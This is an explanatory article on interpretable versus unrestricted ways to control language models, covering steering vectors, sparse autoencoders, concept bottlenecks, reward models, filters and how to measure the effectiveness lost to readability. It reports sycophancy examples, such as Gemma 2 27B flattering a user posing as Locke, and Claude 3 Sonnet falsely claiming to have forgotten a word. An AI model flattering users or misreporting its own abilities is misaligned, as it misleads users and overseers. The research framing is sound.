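# Human-readable control of AI systems and its cost in effectiveness

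## Four ways to control an AI system and what makes one readable

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of text and feedback. Programmers don't write that behaviour as code, so a developer can't remove an unwanted habit by deleting a line. The developer has to change the numbers the model computes while it runs, the route by which it reaches a decision, the signal that trains it, or the text going in and out. A control intervention is any deliberate change of this kind meant to alter what the model does.

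A control intervention is readable, or legible, if a person can state and check the meaning and effect of every part. The rest use whatever works, often a list of several thousand numbers that nobody can put into words. Developers can build each of the four kinds of control either way. Readable controls appeal to anyone who has to vouch for a system, but requiring them rules out many controls that might work better, and researchers disagree about how much effectiveness is lost.

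### One request, four controls

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop flattering its users. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) lists bad advice and the endorsement of false beliefs among its harms. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. A user writing as the philosopher John Locke set out an empiricist position and asked the model to evaluate it. The model replied that it was "an honor to converse with such an influential mind" and then aligned its stated view of knowledge with Locke's.

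Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers while it runs. In the unrestricted version, the developer gathers flattering and honest answers, records the numbers inside the network for each, and subtracts the honest average from the flattering one. The result is a dense vector, a direction that isn't restricted to named parts, and the developer pushes the model's numbers the opposite way. Kelkar and colleagues built their vector from about 2,000 pairs of answers. In the readable version, the developer opens a catalogue of labelled directions, finds one with a label such as "sycophantic praise", and turns it down. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found such a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning it up to five times its highest recorded value made the model tell a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses"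 that the user was "an unmatched genius".

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them. Sun and colleagues use a benchmark that splits sycophancy into parts that would serve as concepts: validating the user's feelings and views, answering indirectly where the user needs clear guidance, and adopting the user's framing, mistakes included. A readable control could score each draft reply on these concepts, add up the scores with fixed weights, and send the draft back if the total was too high. Its unrestricted counterpart would be an ordinary network that judges the draft directly, without first predicting named concepts.

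Training on a reward happens before anyone uses the chatbot. People compare pairs of replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences as a single number, and training shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. Sun and colleagues list biases in the preference data among the suspected causes of sycophancy, so changing the reward might reduce it. A developer who didn't need the reward to be readable would collect new comparisons in which raters mark flattery down, and let the reward model learn whatever pattern separates the good replies from the bad. A developer who wanted a readable reward would use a sparse reward model, which computes its score from a limited set of labelled features, and would put a negative weight on the feature for unearned praise.

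Filters act on a model's input or output and leave the model itself unchanged. A rule-based filter might block any reply whose first sentence contains a compliment from a fixed list. The unrestricted option is a classifier trained on thousands of examples that people have marked as flattering or not, which returns a probability without a reason. Sun and colleagues argue that "I think the answer is A" pressures a model to accommodate the user in a way that "My friend thinks the answer is A" does not. A readable input rule could therefore rewrite the first form as the second.

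The two versions are easy to tell apart for filters but hard to tell apart for steering, because both versions of steering add one list of numbers to another. Seeing how they differ requires knowing what those numbers are.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 46 of them in Gemma 2 27B, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes this running list as the "residual stream", a direct path from input to output. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for each possible next token, adds a token to the text, and starts again.

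A token's activation reflects only that token and the ones before it. Jørgensen and Hansen give the examples "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal." The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, because the words that distinguish the pub from the metal rod come later.

A list of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a recipe for changing all the numbers in fixed proportion. Take a toy network with three numbers per activation. If flattering answers average (3, 1, 0) and honest answers average (1, 1, 1), the difference is (2, 0, −1), and moving against flattery means lowering the first number by two for every one that the third goes up. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) contains the general formula for *N* pairs of answers:

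$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{\text{flattering},i} - a_{\text{objective},i}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Each $a$ is the average activation over the tokens of one answer, $h$ is the activation the model has just computed, and $h'$ replaces $h$. Dividing $d$ by its length keeps only its direction. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push, and a negative value pushes away from flattery.

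All this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions, so that moving along the right direction gives more or less of the concept. The hypothesis does not guarantee that a difference of averages captures only one concept. People may call $d$ "the sycophancy vector" because of the data it came from, but it includes every way the two sets of answers differed on average. Those differences surely include agreement, but perhaps also warmth, length, or how often the word "absolutely" appears, and nobody can tell which by reading the vector's several thousand numbers.

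### Why one neuron takes part in many meanings

Naming individual neurons, the units that each contribute one number, mostly fails to make activations readable, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A developer who switched it off to get rid of citations would also interfere with the model's handling of Korean.

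One explanation is superposition. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts turn up in any given text, a network can give each of thousands of concepts its own direction with only a little interference between them. Each concept then spreads over many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

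Bricken and colleagues add a second cause, which operates even without superposition. In their example, a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the ambiguous neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture alone would not produce language models with one meaning per neuron, and that readable units would have to come from decomposing a model after training.

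### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The usual tool for that decomposition is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder uses $z$ to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

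$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i} z_i\, d_i$$

The SAE learns the table of weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each $d_i$ is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on the current token.

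Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on activity in $z$. The penalty leads the SAE to describe each activation with few features, which is why it is called sparse. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and in all three the average token activated fewer than 300 features.

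Something always gets left over. The error $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture, and in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries it accounted for up to 35% of the variance. No label applies to it. When developers steer with a feature, they usually keep this remainder: they fix the chosen feature $f$ at a value $\alpha$, run the decoder, and add $e$ back in. Since the decoder only adds things up, everything except the change to feature $f$ cancels:

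$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

This is the same operation as steering with a dense vector, except that the size of the push now depends on how active the feature already was. The choice of direction is also restricted, because $d_f$ must be an entry in the dictionary, while a dense vector can point anywhere. The control is readable only if that entry has a correct description.

### How features get their labels

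An SAE does not name the directions it finds. With millions of features, people cannot write the descriptions by hand, so researchers use a language model to write them. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) traces this practice to work in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2 neurons. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a current version of the procedure. A language model receives example texts for a feature and drafts a short description. It then receives new texts and uses the description to predict which of them activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

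A feature's label is a hypothesis, and two labelling models can disagree. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, one language model labelled a feature from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B "Non-English text", while another described it as detecting Korean verb stems for processes or actions. A developer who relied on the first label would expect turning the feature down to affect French and Arabic, while one who relied on the second would not.

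What activates a feature can also differ from what the feature does when someone turns it up. Automatic labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, but steering depends on the feature's effect. Templeton and colleagues treat these as separate claims and test the second by experiment, one feature at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen use human tags instead of labels guessed by a language model. They match features to the topics, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave their own posts, and they drop features that show little sign of influencing the output.

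CBMs reverse the order, so the names come first and training ties the model's internal numbers to them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this for a whole language model with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They define a concept as a variable that takes part in the model's computation, paired with a description of that variable in ordinary language. Their model also has a larger set of unnamed concepts and a remainder to hold whatever the named ones miss, so a single system can be partly readable.

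### Why anyone wants readable controls

The simplest reason is that it helps people find errors. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed it had, which a model of this type cannot do. They checked which features were active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they strengthened that feature, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. They say they might not have thought to look for such a feature in advance. A method that starts from a chosen concept would not have revealed it.

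Readable parts also help developers predict side effects. If a developer knows that a direction stands for unearned praise and nothing else, they can reasonably expect that turning it down won't reduce deserved encouragement. With a dense vector, they have to test for every side effect separately, including those nobody has thought of. Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, a model is interpretable only if its explanation lets people predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance.

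Readability also matters to the people a control affects. If a filter blocks someone's message under a written rule, that person can argue that the rule did not apply or that it is a bad rule. They have nothing to dispute if all they get is a classifier's probability of 0.93. In a CBM, a person who spots a wrongly predicted concept can replace it with the true value and see whether the decision changes.

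These benefits depend on the descriptions being right, and a wrong description may be worse than none because people will rely on it. Madsen and colleagues object to SAEs for this reason, because an SAE describes a finished model that was not trained to compute with the SAE's features. Templeton and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous way to check whether their features capture what the model computes.

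Even if the descriptions are accurate, restricting a control to readable parts may weaken it, because a developer who can use any direction, reward or classifier has all the readable options and others besides. Madsen and colleagues, however, dispute the common view of interpretability as a "tax on capability". Whether a loss can be avoided also depends on its cause. Better methods can correct a poorly chosen feature, a wrong label or a badly set strength. It is less clear whether they can fix a vocabulary gap, where no available readable part expresses what the task needs. A larger dictionary might fill the gap, unless the missing part matches no concept that a person would recognise.

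## What "readable" and "effective" mean, and how to measure the cost

Whether readability weakens a control depends partly on what counts as readable. A developer who adds "Do not flatter the user" to a chatbot's instructions, or prompt, has written plain English, yet nobody can trace how the model turns those words into a less flattering reply. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompts steered models better than every other method they tested. Someone who counts prompts as readable will conclude that the most effective control was a readable one, but by Wu and colleagues' standard it was not, because they list uninterpretability among the drawbacks of prompting.

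### Specification, parts and mechanism

A control has a readable specification if someone has written down in ordinary language what it should do. It has readable parts if a person can say what each component means, as with a labelled feature or a named concept. It has a readable mechanism if a person can work out the output from the parts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes a similar distinction between parts and mechanism, calling a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time.

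Only the specification of a plain-English prompt is readable. People can compare the chatbot's replies with the instruction and complain when the two differ, but the instruction doesn't explain why the model obeys it in one conversation and ignores it in the next. For this reason, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) classes prompts as uninterpretable.

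They put steering vectors in the same class, which may seem odd for a vector with a name like "honesty". The trouble is that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let $v$ be the vector, $\alpha$ the strength of the push, and $J$ a table of how fast each of the model's output scores changes with each number in the activation. A small push changes the output by about $\alpha J v$. Later layers ignore some directions entirely, and for any such direction $v_0$,

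$$J v_0 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad J(v + v_0) = Jv.$$

So $v + v_0$ steers just as well as $v$, and infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour. Successful steering therefore can't show that a vector is the model's own representation of honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this on two open models and five traits, and found that adding random directions at right angles to the vector made a negligible difference on average. The difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect, so their algebraic argument is stronger than the experiment.

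Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found that vectors built from the same examples with seven kinds of prompt steered about equally well but often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. An auditor who doesn't know what a dense vector represents could still store it and replay exactly what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" for the ability to reconstruct an AI agent's actions and "legibility" for the ability to understand them.

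A rule list with ten thousand entries has the opposite problem. Each rule makes sense, but nobody can hold the whole list in mind, and Lipton argues that unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that a person can't work out a decision in their head when there are too many simple rules. How much this matters depends on the reader. Someone whose message the filter blocked needs to see only the rule that fired, but predicting what the filter will do to next month's messages requires the whole list, including the order in which the rules apply.

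Even a few labelled features can fail in the same way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, worked with three features of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder. Turning down any one of them left ordinary tasks intact, but turning down all three emptied the model's soup recipes and tyre-changing instructions of content, leaving grammatical text full of placeholder words. Nothing in the labels suggests this effect. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), which describes models whose units have a fixed meaning by design, includes the same warning that a legible substrate "is not yet a legible model".

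A readable intervention must at least have readable parts. This is stricter than requiring a readable specification, but a person doesn't have to work out the model's whole reply in advance.

### How researchers measure readability

Researchers can't measure readability directly, so they use proxies. The easiest to compute is sparsity, the number of parts in use at once. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with about 50 to 820 active features per token, and a person could plausibly read through 50 labels. But 50 features that nobody can describe are as sparse as 50 with perfect labels. Sparsity also depends on the dictionary. If someone added a dense vector to the dictionary as a single entry, steering with it would count as using one part.

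The automated interpretability score measures how well a feature's label predicts which texts activate the feature, not whether the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well as features from the trained models. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

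The score also doesn't measure what happens when someone turns the feature up. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up the self-disclaimer feature, whose label came from the texts that activate it most. Without steering, 87.5% of Qwen's replies to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When they steered most strongly in the direction that should have produced more disclaimers, none of the replies contained one. At half that strength, Qwen answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent.

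A more direct measure is whether people can predict the output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and only some participants saw its weights. People who saw the weights of a two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the formula's large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance,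 people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the output. If eight numbers can overload a reader, a list of 50 active features may not help much either.

People can also fully understand a false explanation. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) treats understandability and faithfulness as independent properties that need separate tests.

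### Testing a label by intervening

Bhalla and colleagues test faithfulness by changing a part and checking whether the output changes as the part's label implies. Their framework covers several methods. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of readable quantities, the experimenter edits one entry, and a decoder turns the edited list $z'$ back into an activation $\hat{x}'$ for the model to continue from. The entries are features in an SAE and tokens, such as "yoga", in the Logit Lens, a method for reading activations through the model's own output vocabulary.

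They ran the test on ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, with 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The intervention success rate is the share of replies in which the chosen topic appears. Because a strength of 5 can mean a small edit in one method and a large one in another, they compared methods by the relative size of the edit, $\lVert \hat{x}' - x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$.

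A very bad reply can still count as a success. When Bhalla and colleagues pushed a model towards religion, one reply asked "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?", which a keyword detector counts as a success. So they also had a language model rate each reply's coherence, checked its ratings against human ones, and plotted coherence against success. On the simple topics, the Logit Lens and a close variant succeeded in about half to three-fifths of replies while coherence stayed within one point of normal. SAEs, probes and steering vectors offered worse trade-offs, and plain prompting did better than all of these methods.

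This framework checks a part's effect, which the automated score does not do. Its main results come from topics that a word search can detect, and Bhalla and colleagues describe these results as a kind of upper bound, showing how each method performs in the easiest settings.

### What makes a control effective

Effectiveness has at least three components: how far the control moves the target behaviour, what else it changes, and how reliably it works on new inputs. A good average effect on the target can hide poor reliability. Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Every kind of vector they tried pushed the model towards the intended answers on average, but about a third of individual questions moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the question sets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering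 Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) also reviews evidence that steering transfers poorly when prompts differ from those used to build the vector.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measures the reliability and side effects of steering individual SAE features. A feature's stability is the average cosine similarity between its effect in each context and its mean effect. Its collateral spread is the number of other features that move by more than a set threshold, divided by the size of the steered feature's effect on the output. Duan measured 300 features in each of four models and found that statistics available before steering partly predict both quantities. Features that looked clean in advance were more stable and had less collateral spread in GPT-2 small, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did better only on collateral spread. *Sparse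 Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes a related check of whether a feature's later effects stay comparable across contexts.

Side effects are easy to miss with the wrong detector. Researchers often screen for broken text by looking for loops and abnormal lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found steering conditions in which those detectors flagged no replies as broken, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

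### The steering score

Much of the steering literature combines several of these measurements into one number. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the target concept ($C$), how well it relates to the user's instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

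A reply with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores $3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A reply that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignores the question might get 2, 0 and 2, which gives an ordinary average of 1.33 but a steering score of 0. This makes it hard for a method to score well just by repeating the concept.

The score doesn't show whether a control is too weak or too destructive, because it is 1.5 whether the low rating is for the concept or for fluency. It also covers side effects only within the reply, so it wouldn't detect that a control makes the model worse at arithmetic in other tasks. Averaging the score over replies hides unreliability, because a control that scores 1 every time has the same average as one that scores 2 half the time and 0 otherwise.

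### Legibility cost and a fair comparison

Let $E$ be whichever measure of effectiveness a developer has chosen. Let $U$ be all the controls that the developer could build within given limits on data, compute and side effects, and let $R$ be the readable ones among them. Then

$$\text{legibility cost} = \max_{u \in U} E(u) \;-\; \max_{r \in R} E(r).$$

Nobody can observe either maximum. Experiments compare the best controls that researchers found, and the difference in effectiveness is an observed gap. The cost cannot be negative, because every readable control also belongs to $U$, but an observed gap can be if researchers searched harder for readable controls.

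An observed gap is good evidence of the cost only if both sides had the same data and tuning. Wu and colleagues gave their trained methods 144 examples per concept, so they also tested a version of SAE steering that used those examples to choose the feature. For each concept, they picked the best strength on half of the test instructions and measured the score on the other half, so that a lucky choice of strength would not inflate any method's score.

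A fair comparison also needs to test both sides on the same tasks. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raised the average steering score of SAE features at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 by discarding features that had little effect on the output. But each feature was paired with a concept, so discarding a feature also removed its concept from the test. The remaining features were tested on fewer and possibly easier concepts than the methods they were compared with, so the remaining gap may be larger than it looks.

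Matching the side effects of two edits is harder than matching their sizes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen distorted Qwen's activations by the same amount in two ways. Turning down their three features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies, while pushing in random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. A fair comparison therefore has to match the damage to the output, for instance by comparing success rates at equal coherence. The comparison also depends on how the control is applied. Bhalla and colleagues' SAE edits replaced each activation with the SAE's approximation of it, which changed the model before any steering began. Adding the approximation error back in would have removed that handicap.

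Training an SAE takes far more computing power than averaging a few hundred activations, but one dictionary can serve thousands of controls. The compute attributed to each readable control is therefore large if the dictionary serves only that control, but may be small if many controls share it.

Finally, readable control has to be compared with a strong unrestricted method. Orgad and colleagues criticise researchers for "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and recommend prompting and further training as standard baselines. Braun suspects that dense vectors are unreliable because adding one fixed direction is too simple for many behaviours. If so, a feature that matches a dense vector may still be much less effective than the best unrestricted control.

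### Four causes of a gap

Suppose that in a fair comparison, a dense vector for reducing flattery gets a steering score of 1.2 and a readable feature gets 0.5. The gap of 0.7 could have four causes, which a developer can separate by fixing one at a time.

Fitting error means the developer chose a suitable feature but applied it at the wrong strength. The developer can measure this error by keeping the feature, trying a range of strengths, and testing the best one on new prompts. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, fitting error accounted for 0.1 of the gap.

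A labelling error is a wrong description of a feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans and coffee beans instead, so turning it up only sometimes produced coffee. They suspect that noisy labels explain much of the weak performance of SAEs in their tests. The remedy is to relabel each feature by its effect on the output and let the developer choose again. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would mean that labels accounted for 0.2 of the gap.

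Selection error can occur even when every label is accurate. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model broke down and repeated "school". Another feature, which promotes words for hair, produced fluent sentences about hair even though the texts that activate it had no apparent connection to hair. They found that few features are good at both detecting a pattern in the input and producing it in the output, so a developer who chooses features by the texts that activate them will often choose badly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is also suboptimal, across several methods and tasks. Wang and colleagues chose features by how much each one changed the model's confidence in its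 next token, which improved on Arad and colleagues' selection method by about 53% on average. A developer can measure selection error by ignoring the labels, testing every feature on the target behaviour, and keeping the best. If that raises the score to 0.9, selection accounted for another 0.1.

The size of each share depends somewhat on the order of the repairs, since the best strength for one feature may be wrong for another. The developer already has the parts needed to fix all three errors, so enough testing would in principle remove them. But with millions of features and far more combinations, the errors could persist for a long time.

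A vocabulary gap could explain at most the remaining 0.3. Bhalla and colleagues found a clear example of such a gap when they tried to make models write in French. The parts of the Logit Lens are single tokens, and no token means "write in French", so they could not attempt the intervention with it. The SAEs they tested did have a French feature, so another dictionary could fill this gap.

To test for a vocabulary gap, the developer can repeat the search with a larger dictionary or with combinations of a limited number of features. The limit is needed because a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has numbers can usually rebuild any dense vector exactly by adding up thousands of features, but the result would be as hard to follow as the ten-thousand-rule filter. If the gap remains after an extensive search within that limit, the developer can add the dense vector to the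 dictionary and try to describe it. An accurate description would make the vector readable and close the gap. The loss would be permanent only if the vector matched no idea that a person could put into words and check.

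## Whether a restriction must cost something

One argument holds that requiring controls to be readable can reduce their effectiveness but never increase it. Readable controls are a subset of all controls, so the best readable control can't be more effective than the best control overall.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, prove this for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the classifiers that a developer would consider, $\mathcal{H}_I$ the interpretable ones among them, and $R(h)$ the probability that classifier $h$ gets a new case wrong. Then

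$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h).$$

The proof uses no fact about readability. Dziugaite and colleagues deliberately leave the term undefined, and the inequality would hold for any subset of classifiers. This makes the conclusion hard to dispute but also rather uninformative. It shows that the restriction can't improve effectiveness, but not how much effectiveness is lost, so the loss could be zero on every task anyone cares about. The proof also compares the best controls that exist with and without the restriction, which may not be the ones that developers find.

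The argument also assumes a fixed measure of effectiveness. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observe that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they can see its flaws and want to fix them. A readable model that scores slightly lower on a benchmark might therefore do better after a few rounds of repair. The inequality still holds, since the repaired model also belongs to the full set, but a developer who chose by the first benchmark score would never have reached that model.

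### The price of interpretability

To find the size of the cost, someone has to measure how much effectiveness each degree of readability gives up. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, do this for models that make predictions from tables of data. They start from the idea that people read a model piece by piece, for instance one coefficient at a time in a linear formula or one branch at a time in a decision tree. Each such change is an interpretable step, and a path is a series of steps from an empty model to the final one. In the simplest version, a model's interpretability loss $\mathcal{L}(m)$ is the number of steps on the shortest path to it. For every limit $\ell$ on that loss, they look for the model with the lowest prediction error $c(m)$:

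$$\min_{m} \; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell.$$

Plotting the lowest error against $\ell$ gives the trade-off curve.

Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, all on standardized scales. With no coefficients, the mean squared error is 2.04. With one coefficient, on height, it can fall to 0.42. The best formula, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, uses both and has an error of 0.25. Allowing only one coefficient therefore raises the lowest possible error by 0.17.

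Counting steps ignores how much sense the steps make. Heavier children are older on average, yet weight has a negative coefficient in the best formula, because among children of equal height the lighter ones tend to be older. Someone who explained the formula by introducing weight first would pass through a model with an error of 4.74, more than twice that of having no model at all. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which adds up the errors of all the models along the best path:

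$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(m) = \min_{\text{paths to } m} \; \sum_{k} \gamma^k\, c(m_k).$$

Here $m_k$ is the model after $k$ steps. A large $\gamma$ favours short paths, while a small one favours paths whose early models already predict well. With $\gamma = 1$, introducing height at 2.12 and then weight gives a loss of 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38. A three-step path that sets height to 1.70, adds weight, and then raises height to 2.12 gives 0.60 + 0.43 + 0.25 = 1.28. The longer explanation therefore counts as more readable, so how much effectiveness a readability requirement sacrifices depends on how the developer defines readability. The companion paper, *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019), adds that practitioners sometimes prefer a deeper decision tree to a shallow one because they can justify the deeper one more convincingly.

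In one example with real data, a restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Bertsimas and colleagues began with a model that predicted average test scores at Californian schools from only the share of students who qualified for a subsidized lunch. Its error was 0.122. They reduced the error to 0.097 in four steps: adding district income, correcting the coefficient for lunches, adding the share of English learners, and adding spending per student. The best linear model had an error of 0.095, so stopping after four steps left the error only 0.002 higher. This comparison doesn't show how much better a neural network would have done.

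Curves like these measure error on the same data that the models were fitted to. Relaxing the limit $\ell$ adds models to choose from and removes none, so the lowest error on that data can't rise, although error on new data can.

### When scarce data favour the restriction

No developer can pick the best control directly. They pick the one that did best on a limited number of examples, and the more candidates they consider, the likelier it is that one of them did well by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory to separate the two sources of error. If $A(S)$ is the classifier that a learning procedure chooses from training sample $S$, and $R^\star(\mathcal{H})$ is the error of the best classifier in the set, then

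$$R(A(S)) \;=\; \underbrace{R^\star(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(A(S)) - R^\star(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Approximation error is the error that would remain even if the developer chose perfectly, and estimation error is the error added by having to choose on limited evidence. By the subset argument, a restriction can never lower approximation error, but it can lower estimation error, and only the sum of the two matters to the developer.

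Suppose a developer trains a detector for flattery on 1,000 examples. The unrestricted detector has an approximation error of 5% and an estimation error of 6%. Requiring readability adds 2 points to the approximation error and removes 3 from the estimation error, so the readable detector is wrong in 10% of cases and the unrestricted one in 11%. In the usual theoretical bound, estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If both detectors followed that pattern, the lead would change hands as the data grew:

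| Training examples | Unrestricted detector | Readable detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 + 6 = 11% | 7 + 3 = 10% |
| 2,250 | 5 + 4 = 9% | 7 + 2 = 9% |
| 100,000 | 5 + 0.6 = 5.6% | 7 + 0.3 = 7.3% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. With enough data, the estimation errors vanish and only the approximation errors remain, so by the subset argument the readable detector can do no better than the unrestricted one. The readable detector might not lead even with little data. If the unrestricted set contains a nearly perfect classifier, the unrestricted detector's estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples, which is much faster than in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

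This matters for controls built from little data, as reward models sometimes are. It could also matter for steering, where Wu and colleagues gave their trained methods only 144 examples per concept. Choosing one feature from a dictionary, even one with 34 million features, is far less likely to fit the examples by chance than setting several thousand numbers freely.

Readability only partly explains such a win, though. Any equally small set of candidates would reduce estimation error in the same way, whether or not a person could read them. Readable candidates may also help to keep the approximation error low, because people chose their parts for their apparent relevance. A developer who is free to use anything can train both detectors, test them on fresh examples, and keep the better one, so scarce data are a good reason to try readable controls but not to forbid the others.

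A restriction can also make a good control harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues describe easily readable rules made of three conditions joined by "or". For example, a spam filter might block a message if it asks for a password and comes from a stranger, or offers a prize and contains a link, or has an attachment and no text. No algorithm can reliably learn such rules from examples in a reasonable time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Learning becomes feasible if the developer accepts a long list of small "or" conditions that must all hold. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each message, the algorithm has to consider up to 200³, or 8 million, such conditions. The short rule is exactly as accurate as the long one, so requiring it adds no approximation error, but the developer may be unable to find it.

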